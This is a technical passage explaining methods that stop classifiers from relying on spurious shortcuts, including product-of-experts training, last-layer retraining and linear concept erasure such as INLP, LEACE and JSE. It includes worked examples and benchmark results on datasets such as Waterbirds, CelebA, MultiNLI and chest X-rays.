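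If people know what the shortcut is, they can train a small model that uses nothing else. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, call this a bias-only model. In a task with questions about pictures, for example, their bias-only model received the type of question, such as "What color is", but never the picture. They then trained the main model alongside it and multiplied the two models' predicted probabilities, a combination called a product of experts:

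$$\hat p=\mathrm{softmax}(\log p+\log b)$$

Here p is the main model's prediction and b is the bias-only model's. The loss depends on the combined prediction, but training updates only the main model. After training, the main model is used without the bias-only model.

The branch works by shrinking the gradient on examples that the shortcut already solves. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient on the main model's score for the correct label y has the size 1 − p̂_y. In the two-cue example, where the shortcut is right 95% of the time, this gives:

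| Main model's probability for the correct label | No branch | Branch, shortcut right | Branch, shortcut wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (start of training) | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 80% | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.83 |

At the start of training, an example on which the shortcut fails has 19 times the gradient of one on which it works. But the shortcut works on 19 times as many examples, so the two groups' effects on the shortcut's weight in the main model cancel out (0.95 × 0.05 = 0.05 × 0.95). Without the branch, the net push towards the shortcut would be 0.45. The branch already contributes the shortcut's 2.94 to the log-odds, so the main model only has to learn the core feature's 1.39.

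The drawback is that the main model learns little from most of the data. At the start of training, half of the gradient comes from the 5% of examples on which the shortcut fails. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that this effectively reduces the amount of training data. If the shortcut worked on every example, a confident branch would leave the main model with almost nothing to learn.

The calculation also assumes that the shortcut and the rest of the input are independent once the label is fixed. To test what happens when they are not, Clark and colleagues added a token to the start of MultiNLI sentences that usually gave away the label, and a second token at the end that showed whether the first was reliable or random. The branch received only the first token. The main model learned to cancel the branch's contribution when that token was random, and it gave the class the token indicated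 an average probability of 22.5% instead of the correct 33%.

They corrected this by having the main model learn how much weight to give the branch on each input, using a factor g(x) that multiplies log b. The average probability then rose to 34.5%. But the model can set g(x) to zero everywhere and learn the shortcut itself, so they added a penalty that keeps the branch's contribution from becoming uniform.

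They compared these versions with reweighting, which gives each example a weight of one minus the probability the branch assigns to the correct label. The table shows percentage scores on test data where the shortcut is unreliable. In VQA-CP, the picture task, the usual answers to each type of question change between training and test. The passages in Adversarial SQuAD contain a misleading sentence that resembles the question. TriviaQA-CP tests models on questions about places after training them on other questions.

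| | Two-token MultiNLI | VQA-CP | HANS, with BERT | Adversarial SQuAD | TriviaQA-CP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 63.2 | 39.2 | 62.4 | 42.5 | 41.2 |
| Reweighting | 69.8 | 40.1 | 69.2 | 41.6 | 40.1 |
| Product of experts | 71.9 | 39.9 | 67.9 | 47.2 | 44.4 |
| Learned trust | 75.8 | 48.7 | 64.0 | 42.3 | 41.2 |
| Learned trust with penalty | 75.8 | 52.1 | 66.2 | 51.8 | 47.8 |

The last row is probably too favourable, because Clark and colleagues used the test data to choose the strength of the penalty. The method also lowered the score on ordinary SQuAD questions from 80.6% to 75.9%. Reweighting did better than the product of experts on HANS, but much worse when the added token usually ruled out one of the three labels without revealing the right one. In that case, the branch gave the correct label a probability of about 50% on nearly every example, so all the weights were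 nearly equal.

### Several final layers

The last-layer ensemble of Li and colleagues, which kept all the gaps small on UrbanCars, has one final layer for each type of edit and one for unedited images. All of these layers read the same latent representation. A further layer, the shift classifier, estimates which type of edit d an image resembles, and its probabilities weight the scores z_d from the other layers:

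$$z(x)=\sum_d P(d\mid x)\,z_d(x)$$

Li and colleagues use separate layers because edits can interfere with each other. For example, changing an image's texture can make a watermark stand out more. They also block the shift classifier's gradient from reaching the earlier layers, which would otherwise learn to represent the shortcuts better.

On ImageNet, they froze a ResNet-50 and trained only the final layers. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when a test adds a watermark, replaces the texture or swaps the background:

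| | Watermark | Texture | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary final layer | −25.4 | −69.4 | −5.2 |
| One final layer, all edits | −6.7 | −66.8 | −5.1 |
| Several final layers, plain average | −17.8 | −66.5 | −4.8 |
| Several final layers, shift classifier | −6.2 | −61.0 | −3.8 |

Most of the improvement on watermarks came from the edited data, since a single final layer did nearly as well as the full method. The separate layers helped more with texture, but only when combined with the shift classifier. Accuracy on ordinary images barely changed, from 76.4% to 76.3%. The method needs an edit for every shortcut, so people have to know what the shortcuts are.

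### A transformer design for unknown shortcuts

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *MiMu*, try to avoid this requirement in transformers, networks that use attention weights to set how much each word or image patch contributes. They first train a source model with an extra squared-error term in the loss, which penalizes confident mistakes. They then freeze it and train a target model of the same design to match both the labels and the source model's predictions. During this stage, they hide a random 10% to 20% of the attention positions so that the target model can't depend on one fixed region. They also pull its remaining attention weights towards the source model's.

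With BERT, accuracy on HANS rose from 61.5% to 70.7%, compared with 69.2% for reweighting and 67.9% for a product of experts, both of which used hand-made features describing the shortcut. The results were less clear on PAWS, where a model has to decide whether two questions that share most of their words mean the same thing. Accuracy on pairs with different meanings rose from 23.2% to 54.6%, but accuracy on true duplicates fell from 85.2% to 69.8%, so part of the gain on PAWS may come from answering "duplicate" less often. The average of the two accuracies was 62.2%, compared with 54.2% for ordinary training and 69.9% for reweighting.

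The attention changes also seem to matter less for images than for text. On images with a random background and a random watermark, the full method reached 78.7%, the source model alone 77.9% and ordinary training 74.2%. On HANS, a text benchmark, the source model alone reached only 65.5%.

### Retraining only the final layer

The methods so far change how the network trains. Last-layer retraining starts from a network that someone has already trained in the ordinary way. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested whether such a network knows more about birds than its predictions suggest. They trained networks on versions of Waterbirds and then replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey. Worst-group accuracies in per cent were:

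| Training images | Normal test images | Grey backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches 50% of the time | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| Background matches 95% of the time | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| Background always matches | 38.4 | 94.0 |
| Birds on grey | 75.2 | 95.5 |

Even the network trained without any birds on the wrong background could recognise birds well once the background was removed. It had learned useful features for the bird, but its final layer gave too much weight to the background.

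Their remedy, deep feature reweighting (DFR), is last-layer retraining on data with equal groups:

1. Train the whole network in the ordinary way, without group labels.
2. Freeze everything except the final layer, and compute the latent representation h(x) of each example in a held-out set with group labels. For a ResNet-50, this is a vector of 2,048 numbers.
3. Keep all of the smallest group and draw equally many examples from each of the others.
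4. Discard the old final layer and fit a new one, with weights W and offsets a, by logistic regression:

$$\min_{W,a}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(Wh(x_i)+a,\;y_i\big)+\gamma\lVert W\rVert_1$$

The penalty γ‖W‖₁ drives many weights to exactly zero, which helps because the balanced set is small compared with the number of features. Kirichenko and colleagues repeat steps 3 and 4 ten times with different random subsets and average the weights. They found that held-out data worked much better than reusing the training data. Once the representations are available, fitting a new layer on 1.2 million images takes minutes on a single graphics processor.

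These were the original results in 2022, in per cent:

| | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, worst group | 74.9 | 46.9 | 65.9 | 55.6 |
| Group DRO, worst group | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 69.9 |
| DFR, worst group | 92.9 | 88.3 | 74.7 | 70.1 |
| Ordinary training, average | 98.1 | 95.3 | 82.8 | 92.1 |
| DFR, average | 94.2 | 91.3 | 82.1 | 87.2 |

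DFR roughly matched group DRO on three of the four datasets, even though it used no group labels for the training data. It lowered average accuracy by 1 to 5 points.

DFR also changes how one should choose a network, because a network's original worst-group accuracy is a poor guide to how well it will do with a new final layer. Wang and colleagues compared two ways of training the earlier layers on Waterbirds. The worst-group accuracies were 69.0% and 78.9% before they retrained the final layers, and 90.6% and 90.3% afterwards. ProME retrains the final layer of every saved version of the network before choosing one.

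Like other methods that rely on group labels, DFR can miss shortcuts that nobody has labelled. When Li and colleagues gave it only the background labels in UrbanCars, the accuracy lost to misleading backgrounds fell from 14.6 to 9.8 points, but the loss from misleading objects rose from 11.3 to 13.6. With both sets of labels, accuracy was only about 44% when both shortcuts were misleading. Alavi, however, reports a worst-group accuracy of 86.9% for DFR on the same dataset. The ordinary networks in the two papers performed about equally badly, so the gap in DFR's results probably comes from how each team retrained the final layer.

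### Why does last-layer retraining work?

In 2023, Tyler LaBonte and colleagues reported that last-layer retraining improved worst-group accuracy even when the held-out data were as unbalanced as the training data. They called this a "free lunch" because the improvement seemed to require no new information about the groups. Hill and colleagues investigated why the improvement occurred.

Their first hypothesis was based on neural collapse, in which the representations of all training examples in a class move towards the class average. Most landbirds in Waterbirds are on land, so the landbird average mostly reflects birds on land, and a final layer fitted to it would be biased. Collapse doesn't affect held-out examples, so retraining the final layer on them might lead gradient descent to a max-margin solution that treats the groups more equally.

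To test this, they measured the spread within classes relative to the spread between them:

$$\mathcal{NC}_1=\frac{1}{K}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(\Sigma_{\text{within}}\,\Sigma_{\text{between}}^{\dagger}\big)$$

where K is the number of classes, the Σ terms are covariance matrices and † marks a pseudo-inverse. The value approaches zero under complete collapse. Storing the matrices for a ResNet-50 would take 150 GiB of memory, so they estimated the value from random vectors, which took about 2.3 MiB.

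The evidence did not support the hypothesis. Even after more than three times the usual amount of training, the measure had not approached zero on any of the four benchmarks, and it was similar on training and held-out data. The retrained layer was still far from the max-margin solution after ten times the usual number of steps. A group's smallest margin also predicted its test accuracy poorly. The correlations reached about 0.5 on CelebA and MultiNLI, but were below 0.3 on Waterbirds and close to zero on CivilComments.

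Hill and colleagues then tested a simpler explanation, that the held-out data had better group balance than the training data. They set the group ratio, which is the size of the minority group divided by that of the majority group, to 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 or 1.0 separately for the training and held-out sets. A ratio of 1.0 in the held-out set amounts to DFR. They kept the classes equal in size and the amount of data at each stage constant. The ordinary comparison networks also trained on the held-out data, so retraining had no advantage in the number of examples.

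Retraining produced a significant gain only when the held-out set had a higher group ratio than the training set, and it did harm when the ratio was lower. A final layer retrained at a given ratio also performed much like a whole network trained at that ratio. The correlations between the worst-group accuracies of retrained and ordinary models were:

| | Average correlation | Range over held-out group ratios |
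|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.93 | 0.90 to 0.96 |
| CelebA | 0.74 | 0.35 to 0.93 |
| CivilComments | 1.00 | 0.995 to 0.999 |
| MultiNLI | 0.80 | 0.74 to 0.87 |

Each correlation is based on only five ratios, so the direct comparison of gains and losses is stronger evidence. On MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy fell as the groups approached equal size, which fits the earlier finding that equal group sizes are not best for that dataset.

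The result also held at the benchmarks' natural group ratios, where retraining on data as unbalanced as the training set either lowered worst-group accuracy or left it within one standard deviation of ordinary training. Hill and colleagues attribute the apparent improvement in the 2023 experiments to two features of their design. On CelebA and CivilComments, the original networks had been trained with oversampled classes, which can make worst-group accuracy collapse, so retraining was compared with a weak baseline. On Waterbirds, the held-out data came from the validation set, which has better group balance than the training set.

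Retraining the final layer can still repair a network trained with a bad class-balancing method. On CelebA, weighting the classes in the loss gave very poor worst-group accuracy, but retraining that layer with balanced classes raised it to the level of the best class-balanced network. Fitting one linear layer on fixed features avoids the instability that affects the whole network. In three combinations of balancing methods, retraining beat every ordinary network by at least one standard deviation, so group balance explains most of the gain but perhaps not all. Hill and colleagues also leave open how networks come to learn both core features and shortcuts.

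### Balancing groups without group labels

Automatic feature reweighting (AFR), which Shikai Qiu and colleagues introduced in 2023, retrains the final layer on held-out data that are as unbalanced as the training data. It gives more weight to examples that the original network handles badly:

$$\omega_i\propto\beta_{y_i}\,e^{-\gamma\hat p_i}$$

where p̂ᵢ is the network's probability for the correct label, β is one divided by the size of the class, and γ controls how much the mistakes count. With γ = 0, the weights only balance the classes.

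The formula can balance groups without using group labels. Suppose 95% of the landbirds are on land, and the network gives the correct label an average probability of 0.99 for landbirds on land and 0.20 for landbirds on water. If every bird has its group's average and γ is 4, each landbird on water counts e^{4 × 0.79}, or about 24, times as much as one on land. The landbirds on water then make up 55% of the total landbird weight instead of 5%. Hill and colleagues argue that this implicit balancing is the main reason AFR works.

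The method needs held-out data because a large network may give the labels of nearly all training examples a probability close to 1, and the weights would then hardly differ. Labelling errors can also cause problems, since a mislabelled landbird gets a low probability for its recorded label and therefore a high weight.

### Final-layer faults and missing features

A new final layer can only use what the earlier layers represent. Alavi tested a version of PEEL that trains only the final layer on edited images. On the two-shortcut version of Waterbirds, with a pretrained ResNet-50, this version reached a worst-group accuracy of 95.7%, compared with 98.2% for retraining the whole network. On the cat and dog images with four artificial shortcuts, with a ResNet-18 trained from scratch, it reached 19.0%, compared with 71.3% for the whole network.

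The first network's fault was mostly in its final layer, but the second, in Alavi's interpretation, had never learned to represent the animals. A simple calculation supports this by showing that the original network could have reached its 99.2% accuracy on data like its training data using the shortcuts alone. Each of the four shortcuts was right 95% of the time, so a majority vote among them, with ties broken at random, would be right 99.3% of the time. DFR, which used group labels, reached only 43.6% accuracy on the worst group, worse than random guessing.

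These two experiments don't show that pretraining alone makes the difference, because they also differed in their images, networks and shortcuts. Kirichenko and colleagues found that networks trained from scratch can learn core features too. The top half of each image they made showed a handwritten 0 or 1 as the shortcut, and the bottom half showed another digit, a piece of clothing, or a car or truck as the harder core feature. They then fitted a linear probe on balanced data to test whether it could read the core feature from each network's latent representation.

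When the shortcut matched the label in 95% or 99% of the training images, the probe did almost as well as a network trained on the bottom half alone. When the shortcut always matched, the networks' own worst-group accuracy was 0% on all three datasets. The probe could still classify the digits and clothing well, but not the cars and trucks. A core feature is therefore most likely to be missing when the shortcuts leave almost no training errors to correct and the core feature is much harder to learn.

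A probe of this kind takes little compute and can help in choosing a remedy. If it predicts the core feature accurately on balanced data, a new final layer may be enough. If it fails, the feature may be missing or present in a form that a linear layer can't use. Either way, the earlier layers need to change.

Some networks fall between these two cases. Image networks often classify objects by texture more than shape. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained only the final layer of a ResNet-50 on images with altered textures, then tested the network on images that combined one object's shape with another's texture. The share of shape-based decisions rose from 21.4% to 34.0%, whereas training the whole network on the altered images raised it to 81.4%. Both methods reduced accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs, from 76.0% to 65.1% when only the final layer was retrained and to 60.3% when the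 whole network was trained.

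## How does latent orthogonalization remove a shortcut from a representation?

Last-layer retraining gives a shortcut less weight but leaves it in the latent representation. Latent orthogonalization deletes it from there, so that a new final layer can't use it. The usual version assumes that the shortcut occupies a few of the hundreds or thousands of directions in a representation z. If the columns of a matrix V are unit vectors along those directions, at right angles to one another, the deletion is a projection:

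$$z'=(I-VV^\top)\,z$$

Here Vᵀz measures how far z extends in each shortcut direction. Multiplying by V turns these measurements back into a vector, which the formula subtracts. With one shortcut direction, a ResNet-50 representation of 2,048 numbers loses one dimension and keeps 2,047. The earlier layers stay frozen. (Later sections cover penalties that separate features during training, and projections of the gradient during fine-tuning.)

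Finding V is the hard part. In Waterbirds, bird type and background are so closely correlated that a search for directions that predict the background can also find directions that predict the bird type.

### Finding the shortcut's directions

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), the method in *Null It Out* (Ravfogel et al., 2020), trains a linear probe to predict the shortcut from the representation z, deletes the direction of the probe's weights from z, and trains another probe on what remains. It repeats these steps because several directions can each carry part of the information, so one deletion is usually not enough.

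Removing a single well-chosen direction can work about as well as removing many. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah and colleagues (2022) removed only the direction between the average representations of the two groups they wanted to make indistinguishable. In experiments on gender in word representations, this prevented linear classifiers from recovering gender about as well as 35 rounds of iterative nullspace projection (INLP) did, and it changed the rest of the space less.

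Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) prove in *LEACE* that no linear classifier can predict the shortcut better than a constant guess if and only if the average representation is the same for every value of the shortcut. This is equivalent to zero covariance between the shortcut and every coordinate of z. The proof relies on the usual losses being convex, which means that a linear predictor's average loss on a group of examples with the same shortcut value is at least its loss at the group's average point. If all the groups share the same average point, a constant guess does just as well.

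Their method, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), makes the averages equal while changing the representations as little as possible in mean squared distance. It has a direct formula:

$$r(z)=z-W^{+}P\,W\,\big(z-\mathbb{E}[z]\big)$$

W rescales the data so that every direction has the same variance and no two are correlated. P then picks out the part that covaries with the shortcut, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. For a two-valued shortcut s and data centred on zero, this simplifies to

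$$r(z)=z-\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(z,s)}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat s)}\,\hat s$$

where ŝ is the best linear estimate of s from z. LEACE therefore estimates the shortcut from the representation and subtracts whatever rises and falls with that estimate.

### What LEACE does to a correlated task

Suppose y is +1 for waterbirds and −1 for landbirds, and s is +1 for water backgrounds and −1 for land backgrounds. Each variable takes its two values equally often, and the correlation between y and s is 0.9, so they match in 95% of the images. The representation is the pair (y, s).

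The ideal projection would delete the second number and keep the first. But the average representation on water is (0.9, 1) and the average on land is (−0.9, −1), because most birds on water are waterbirds. To make these averages equal, LEACE has to remove the direction (0.9, 1), which leaves

$$(y-0.9\,s,\;0)$$

The first number still has the sign of y, but its size now depends on the group. The last column of the table shows how often the sign is right when the number includes random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2.

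| | Share of images | Before LEACE | After LEACE | Sign right with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 47.5% | −1 | −0.1 | 69% |
| Landbird on water | 2.5% | −1 | −1.9 | nearly 100% |
| Waterbird on land | 2.5% | +1 | +1.9 | nearly 100% |
| Waterbird on water | 47.5% | +1 | +0.1 | 69% |

The variance of the first number falls from 1 to 0.19, and the minority groups account for nearly all of the remaining variance. Before LEACE, the same noise would almost never have changed the number's sign. The majority groups are now the harder ones to classify, because their background now counts as evidence against the correct class.

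When y and s have correlation r, LEACE leaves y − rs, which has size 1 − r in the majority groups and 1 + r in the minority groups. LEACE therefore damages y most when the shortcut is strongest. With balanced data, r is zero, so LEACE removes the background and leaves y unchanged.

LEACE would do even more damage to a network that had already learned to ignore the background. If the network's representation consisted only of y, LEACE would delete all of it, because y predicts s.

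INLP fails differently in this example. A fully trained first probe would use only s, and removing s would leave y intact. But y still predicts the background 95% of the time, so the second probe would use y, and the second projection would remove y, which the task depends on.

### Estimating the task and the shortcut together

Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024), in *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation*, therefore look for the shortcut and task directions at once. Their method, JSE, trains one probe for the shortcut and one for the task, and requires the two weight vectors to be at right angles. It deletes the task direction from a working copy of the data and repeats the search until the copy has no task direction left. JSE then adds the latest shortcut direction to V and starts the whole procedure again to find the next one.

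Two statistical tests determine when to stop removing directions. A direction counts as part of the shortcut only if it predicts the shortcut better than always guessing the more common value would, and better than it predicts the task. In the example with two numbers, the second test would keep y from being removed, because y predicts the type of bird perfectly but the background only 95% of the time.

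Holstege and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on versions of Waterbirds with different correlations, applied each method to its last layer, and tested on images where the background was uninformative. When the background matched the bird in half of the training images, every method had a worst-group accuracy between 87% and 88%. When it matched in 90%, the accuracies in per cent were:

| | Ordinary training | INLP | LEACE | JSE |
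|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 98.4 | 71.8 | 61.1 | 91.9 |
| Landbird on water | 77.5 | 89.8 | 91.1 | 89.6 |
| Waterbird on land | 72.9 | 92.7 | 95.4 | 89.6 |
| Waterbird on water | 92.0 | 79.7 | 78.6 | 88.8 |

LEACE produced the reversal expected from the worked example. The two minority groups became the easiest to classify, and landbirds on land, the easiest group after ordinary training, became the hardest. After INLP, one model classified a waterbird as a landbird because of the water behind it.

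JSE kept all four groups close together on Waterbirds, but its advantage did not extend to text. These are the worst-group accuracies on three datasets, again with a 90% match in training:

| | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.4 | 55.3 | 49.7 |
| INLP | 71.8 | 57.4 | 48.1 |
| LEACE | 61.1 | 59.6 | 67.6 |
| JSE | 87.8 | 74.4 | 63.4 |

The shortcut in this version of MultiNLI was a pair of exclamation marks at the end of the second sentence. Holstege and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning BERT makes the task and shortcut directions overlap, which would violate JSE's assumption that they are at right angles.

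JSE needs a shortcut label for every example it learns from, and anyone with such labels could instead rebalance the data and retrain the final layer. Holstege and colleagues describe JSE's accuracy as competitive with that of group DRO and Just Train Twice, but their main aim is to clarify which features a model uses.

### Regression residuals

Statisticians use a similar method to adjust for unwanted variables. They predict each feature from those variables by linear regression and keep only the residual, the part that the regression cannot explain. If the rows of Z are the representations of all the examples, and the columns of S are the unwanted variables, the residuals are

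$$Z^{c}=\big(I-S(S^\top S)^{-1}S^\top\big)\,Z$$

Latent orthogonalization is also a projection, but it acts across examples instead of across the coordinates of one representation. For a single two-valued shortcut, it replaces the estimate ŝ in the LEACE formula with the true value s. In the worked example, ŝ equals s, so the residual is again y − 0.9s. The method requires the true value of the shortcut for every new example.

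Residuals remove a linear dependence from a model's score, but most classifiers then turn this score into a probability with a non-linear function, so the average probability can still differ between groups. Suppose every patient in one group has a score of −2, while half the patients in another have 0 and half have −4. Both groups have an average score of −2, but the average predicted probability is 12% in the first and 26% in the second.

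Rügamer, Kolb and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizing Orthogonalization for Models with Non-Linearities*, extend the method to remove this remaining dependence. They use the fact that a fitted logistic regression behaves approximately like a weighted linear regression, which gives them a projection that accounts for the non-linear step. They tested it on chest X-rays from the MIMIC-CXR dataset, with a classifier for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). The table shows how strongly its predictions depended on three patient characteristics, measured by the coefficients of a regression:

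| | Age | Race (Black) | Sex (male) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 2.237 | −0.483 | 0.064 |
| Ordinary residuals | 0.453 | −0.117 | 0.014 |
| Non-linear extension | −0.011 | −0.001 | 0.001 |

The coefficients for age and race were still statistically significant after ordinary residualization, but no coefficients were significant after the extended version. The coefficients measure only dependence, and a classifier can be independent of age without being accurate.

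### What zero correlation proves

A shortcut can have zero correlation with a representation and still be fully recoverable from it. In the worked example, y − 0.9s has zero correlation with s, but it takes a different value for each of the four groups. The background is water if the value is 0.1 or −1.9 and land otherwise, so a non-linear rule can recover it perfectly.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, measured how much non-linear information survives LEACE. They applied it to the representations of CelebA photographs from four large image models, then tried to predict the erased attribute for 85 pairs of a task and an attribute, such as smiling and high cheekbones. On the data used to fit LEACE, a linear probe had an AUC of exactly 0.5, which is chance level. On new photographs, linear classifiers scored 0.54 to 0.55, because the averages are only approximately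 equal outside the fitting data. Small non-linear networks scored 0.86 to 0.90.

Non-linear information that remains after the projection is a bigger problem in the middle of a network than just before a final linear layer, because later layers can turn it back into a linear feature. Belrose and colleagues therefore apply LEACE at every layer of a language model in turn.

*Shielded Representations* (2023) uses non-linear probes instead of linear ones. It moves each representation along the probe's gradient towards its decision boundary, then repeats with a new probe. For a linear probe, each step is the same as in INLP. The result still depends on how good the probes are.

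### Why probes can mislead

Another weakness of probes is that they can use task features to predict the shortcut. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove that this can happen with a max-margin probe even when the representation stores task and shortcut in separate coordinates and the shortcut's coordinates are enough to predict it perfectly.

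The examples closest to the probe's decision boundary determine its weights. Suppose the images with the faintest backgrounds all show a bird that matches the background. The probe can then increase its margin on those images by giving some weight to the bird, even though this doesn't improve its accuracy. INLP will then delete a direction that contains information about both the background and the bird.

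The first projection then mixes the two kinds of feature, and later projections can't undo this. A classifier that used only the bird can start to depend on the background. Each further projection also tends to shorten the representation, so enough of them can reduce it to zero. In experiments on text and synthetic data, Kumar and colleagues found that INLP removed more of the task's features as the correlation grew, until the classifier was guessing at random.

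In a similar test, Holstege and colleagues trained BERT only on sentence pairs without the added exclamation marks, so that it would not learn to rely on them, and then applied each erasure method. JSE left the model's accuracy unchanged, as a good method should, while the other methods reduced it more as the correlation in their fitting data grew.

A probe's accuracy is therefore weak evidence of whether a representation contains the shortcut. In the Waterbirds training set, a probe can predict the background in 95% of images from the bird alone, even if the network doesn't represent the background. Testing the probe on balanced data avoids this problem. After LEACE, a linear probe that uses the same data scores at chance because of how the formula is constructed, even if some of the shortcut remains. Testing non-linear probes on new data helps detect what is left.

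### Protecting the task

Several later methods try to erase the shortcut without damaging the task. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, add a second condition to LEACE. Their projection P, called SPLICE, has to remove the covariance with the shortcut while keeping the covariance with the task label exactly as it was:

$$P\,\mathrm{Cov}(z,s)=0\qquad\text{and}\qquad P\,\mathrm{Cov}(z,y)=\mathrm{Cov}(z,y)$$

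In the worked example, this leaves

$$\frac{y-0.9\,s}{0.19}\,(1,\;0.9)$$

This is the same number as before, multiplied by about 5.3. Any noise in it grows by the same factor, so the majority groups are no easier to classify. The paper proves more generally that retraining a linear classifier without a penalty on its weights leads to the same predictions for all projections that delete the same directions. SPLICE can help when there is such a penalty, since the classifier no longer needs large weights to use the task feature. It can also help when the final layer stays frozen, as is common with language models.

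He and colleagues prove that the conflict comes from the goal itself. Suppose a linear score is d higher for waterbirds than for landbirds on both backgrounds, and the share of waterbirds is β higher on water than on land. If the score ignored the background, its average would be βd higher on water. LEACE requires equal averages on the two backgrounds, so birds of the same type must score βd lower on water than on land. In the worked example, β is 0.9 and d is 2, so landbirds score 1.8 lower on water (−1.9) than on land (−0.1).

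Their alternative, task-conditional LEACE, makes the averages equal only among examples with the same task label. It removes the covariance between z and s within each label:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(z,s\mid y=+1)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\mathrm{Cov}(z,s\mid y=-1)$$

Within each label in the worked example, y is constant, so only the second coordinate covaries with s. The method leaves (y, 0.9y), which contains the type of bird and no information about the background beyond what the type of bird implies. The same distinction separates the two independence penalties in the section on training losses. The method requires task and shortcut labels for fitting, but not for use on new examples.

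He and colleagues tested both versions on 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The task was to detect a pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), and the shortcut was a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat it. A tube was present in 39% of the images with a pneumothorax and about 1% of the others. The table gives AUCs for representations from RAD-DINO, a model trained on chest X-rays:

| | No erasure | LEACE | Task-conditional LEACE |
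|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| – cases with a tube against images with neither | 0.949 | 0.614 | 0.887 |
| – cases without a tube against images with neither | 0.886 | 0.808 | 0.854 |
| Pneumothorax, small non-linear network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Chest tube, among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

After LEACE, a pneumothorax with a tube was harder for the linear classifier to detect than one without, the same reversal as in Waterbirds. The non-linear network's performance fell much less, so LEACE had mostly made the diagnosis harder for linear classifiers to detect rather than removing it from the representation. Some of the overall drop is desirable, because a classifier that stops using tubes should do worse on data where tubes are informative. But LEACE also lowered accuracy on images without a tube, and the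 task-conditional version lowered it less.

Neither version removed all the information about tubes, as the last row shows. The test images also came from the same hospital as the training images, so the experiment doesn't measure what happens when tubes stop predicting the diagnosis. On CelebA, the task-conditional version helped mainly where the task and the attribute were strongly associated. The average benefit over all 85 pairs was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

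On these X-rays, ordinary residualization was worse than no erasure. Depending on the image model, it raised the AUC for detecting a tube among patients with the same diagnosis by 0.07 to 0.14. The worked example suggests why, since residualization turns a representation that contains only y into y − 0.9s, which adds information about the shortcut.

*Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) trains one branch to predict the task and another to predict the shortcut, using shortcut labels estimated with an image-generating model. It then removes from each branch the directions that the other one uses. Removing directions from both branches is meant to keep information about the bird out of the estimated shortcut. The paper reports the best worst-group accuracy on four benchmarks among methods without group labels. The system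 also trains with group DRO on the estimated labels, so this result doesn't show how much the projection contributes.

### Learning what to delete from the training loss

All the methods so far use real or guessed shortcut labels, but Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) use none in *Low-rank Orthogonal Subspace Intervention for Generalizable Face Forgery Detection*. Their method, SeLop, classifies faces as real or manipulated using CLIP, which represents an image as one vector for each small patch and another that summarizes the whole image. They found that 32 directions account for over 75% of the variance in CLIP's patch vectors, and argue that these directions mostly encode identity, background and other information unrelated to forgery.

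SeLop deletes 32 directions from the patch vectors at each of CLIP's last 12 layers. CLIP itself stays frozen. Training adjusts only the deleted directions, in a matrix Q, and the final classifier, about 0.39 million numbers in all. The only objective is ordinary cross-entropy on the training labels:

$$\min_{Q,f}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\ell\big(f(X(I-QQ^\top)),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Wang and colleagues say that this loss is enough by itself to find the directions to delete. If Q captures a shortcut, deleting it improves generalization. If Q captures real evidence of forgery, deleting it raises the loss, so training moves Q away from that evidence.

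Deleting a useful shortcut also raises the loss, because the loss measures performance on the training data, where the shortcut helps. In the example from the first section, the core feature is right 80% of the time and the shortcut 95%. If a model has to delete one of them, the lowest possible cross-entropy is 0.50 without the shortcut and 0.20 without the core feature, so training would delete the core feature.

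Still, SeLop performed well on new data. After training on one collection of manipulated videos, FaceForensics++, it had these AUCs on single frames from other collections:

| | Celeb-DF v1 | Celeb-DF v2 | DFDC | DFD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified CLIP | 0.781 | 0.763 | 0.742 | 0.828 |
| Forensics-Adapter | 0.914 | 0.900 | 0.843 | 0.933 |
| SeLop | 0.924 | 0.901 | 0.853 | 0.926 |
| Only the directions SeLop deletes | 0.543 | 0.544 | 0.661 | 0.619 |

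SeLop may work as a compact form of fine-tuning. Changing the inputs to 12 layers can make faint traces of forgery easier for later layers to use, whether or not the deleted directions contain a shortcut. Forensics-Adapter, which adapts CLIP by adding a trainable module, did almost as well, so much of the gain over unmodified CLIP may come simply from adapting it to the task.

SeLop may also remove variation unrelated to the label, such as differences in lighting or identity. Keeping these directions does not lower the training loss, and removing them could make the model more robust to new faces and cameras. But this would not be shortcut removal, because these directions did not predict the label in training.

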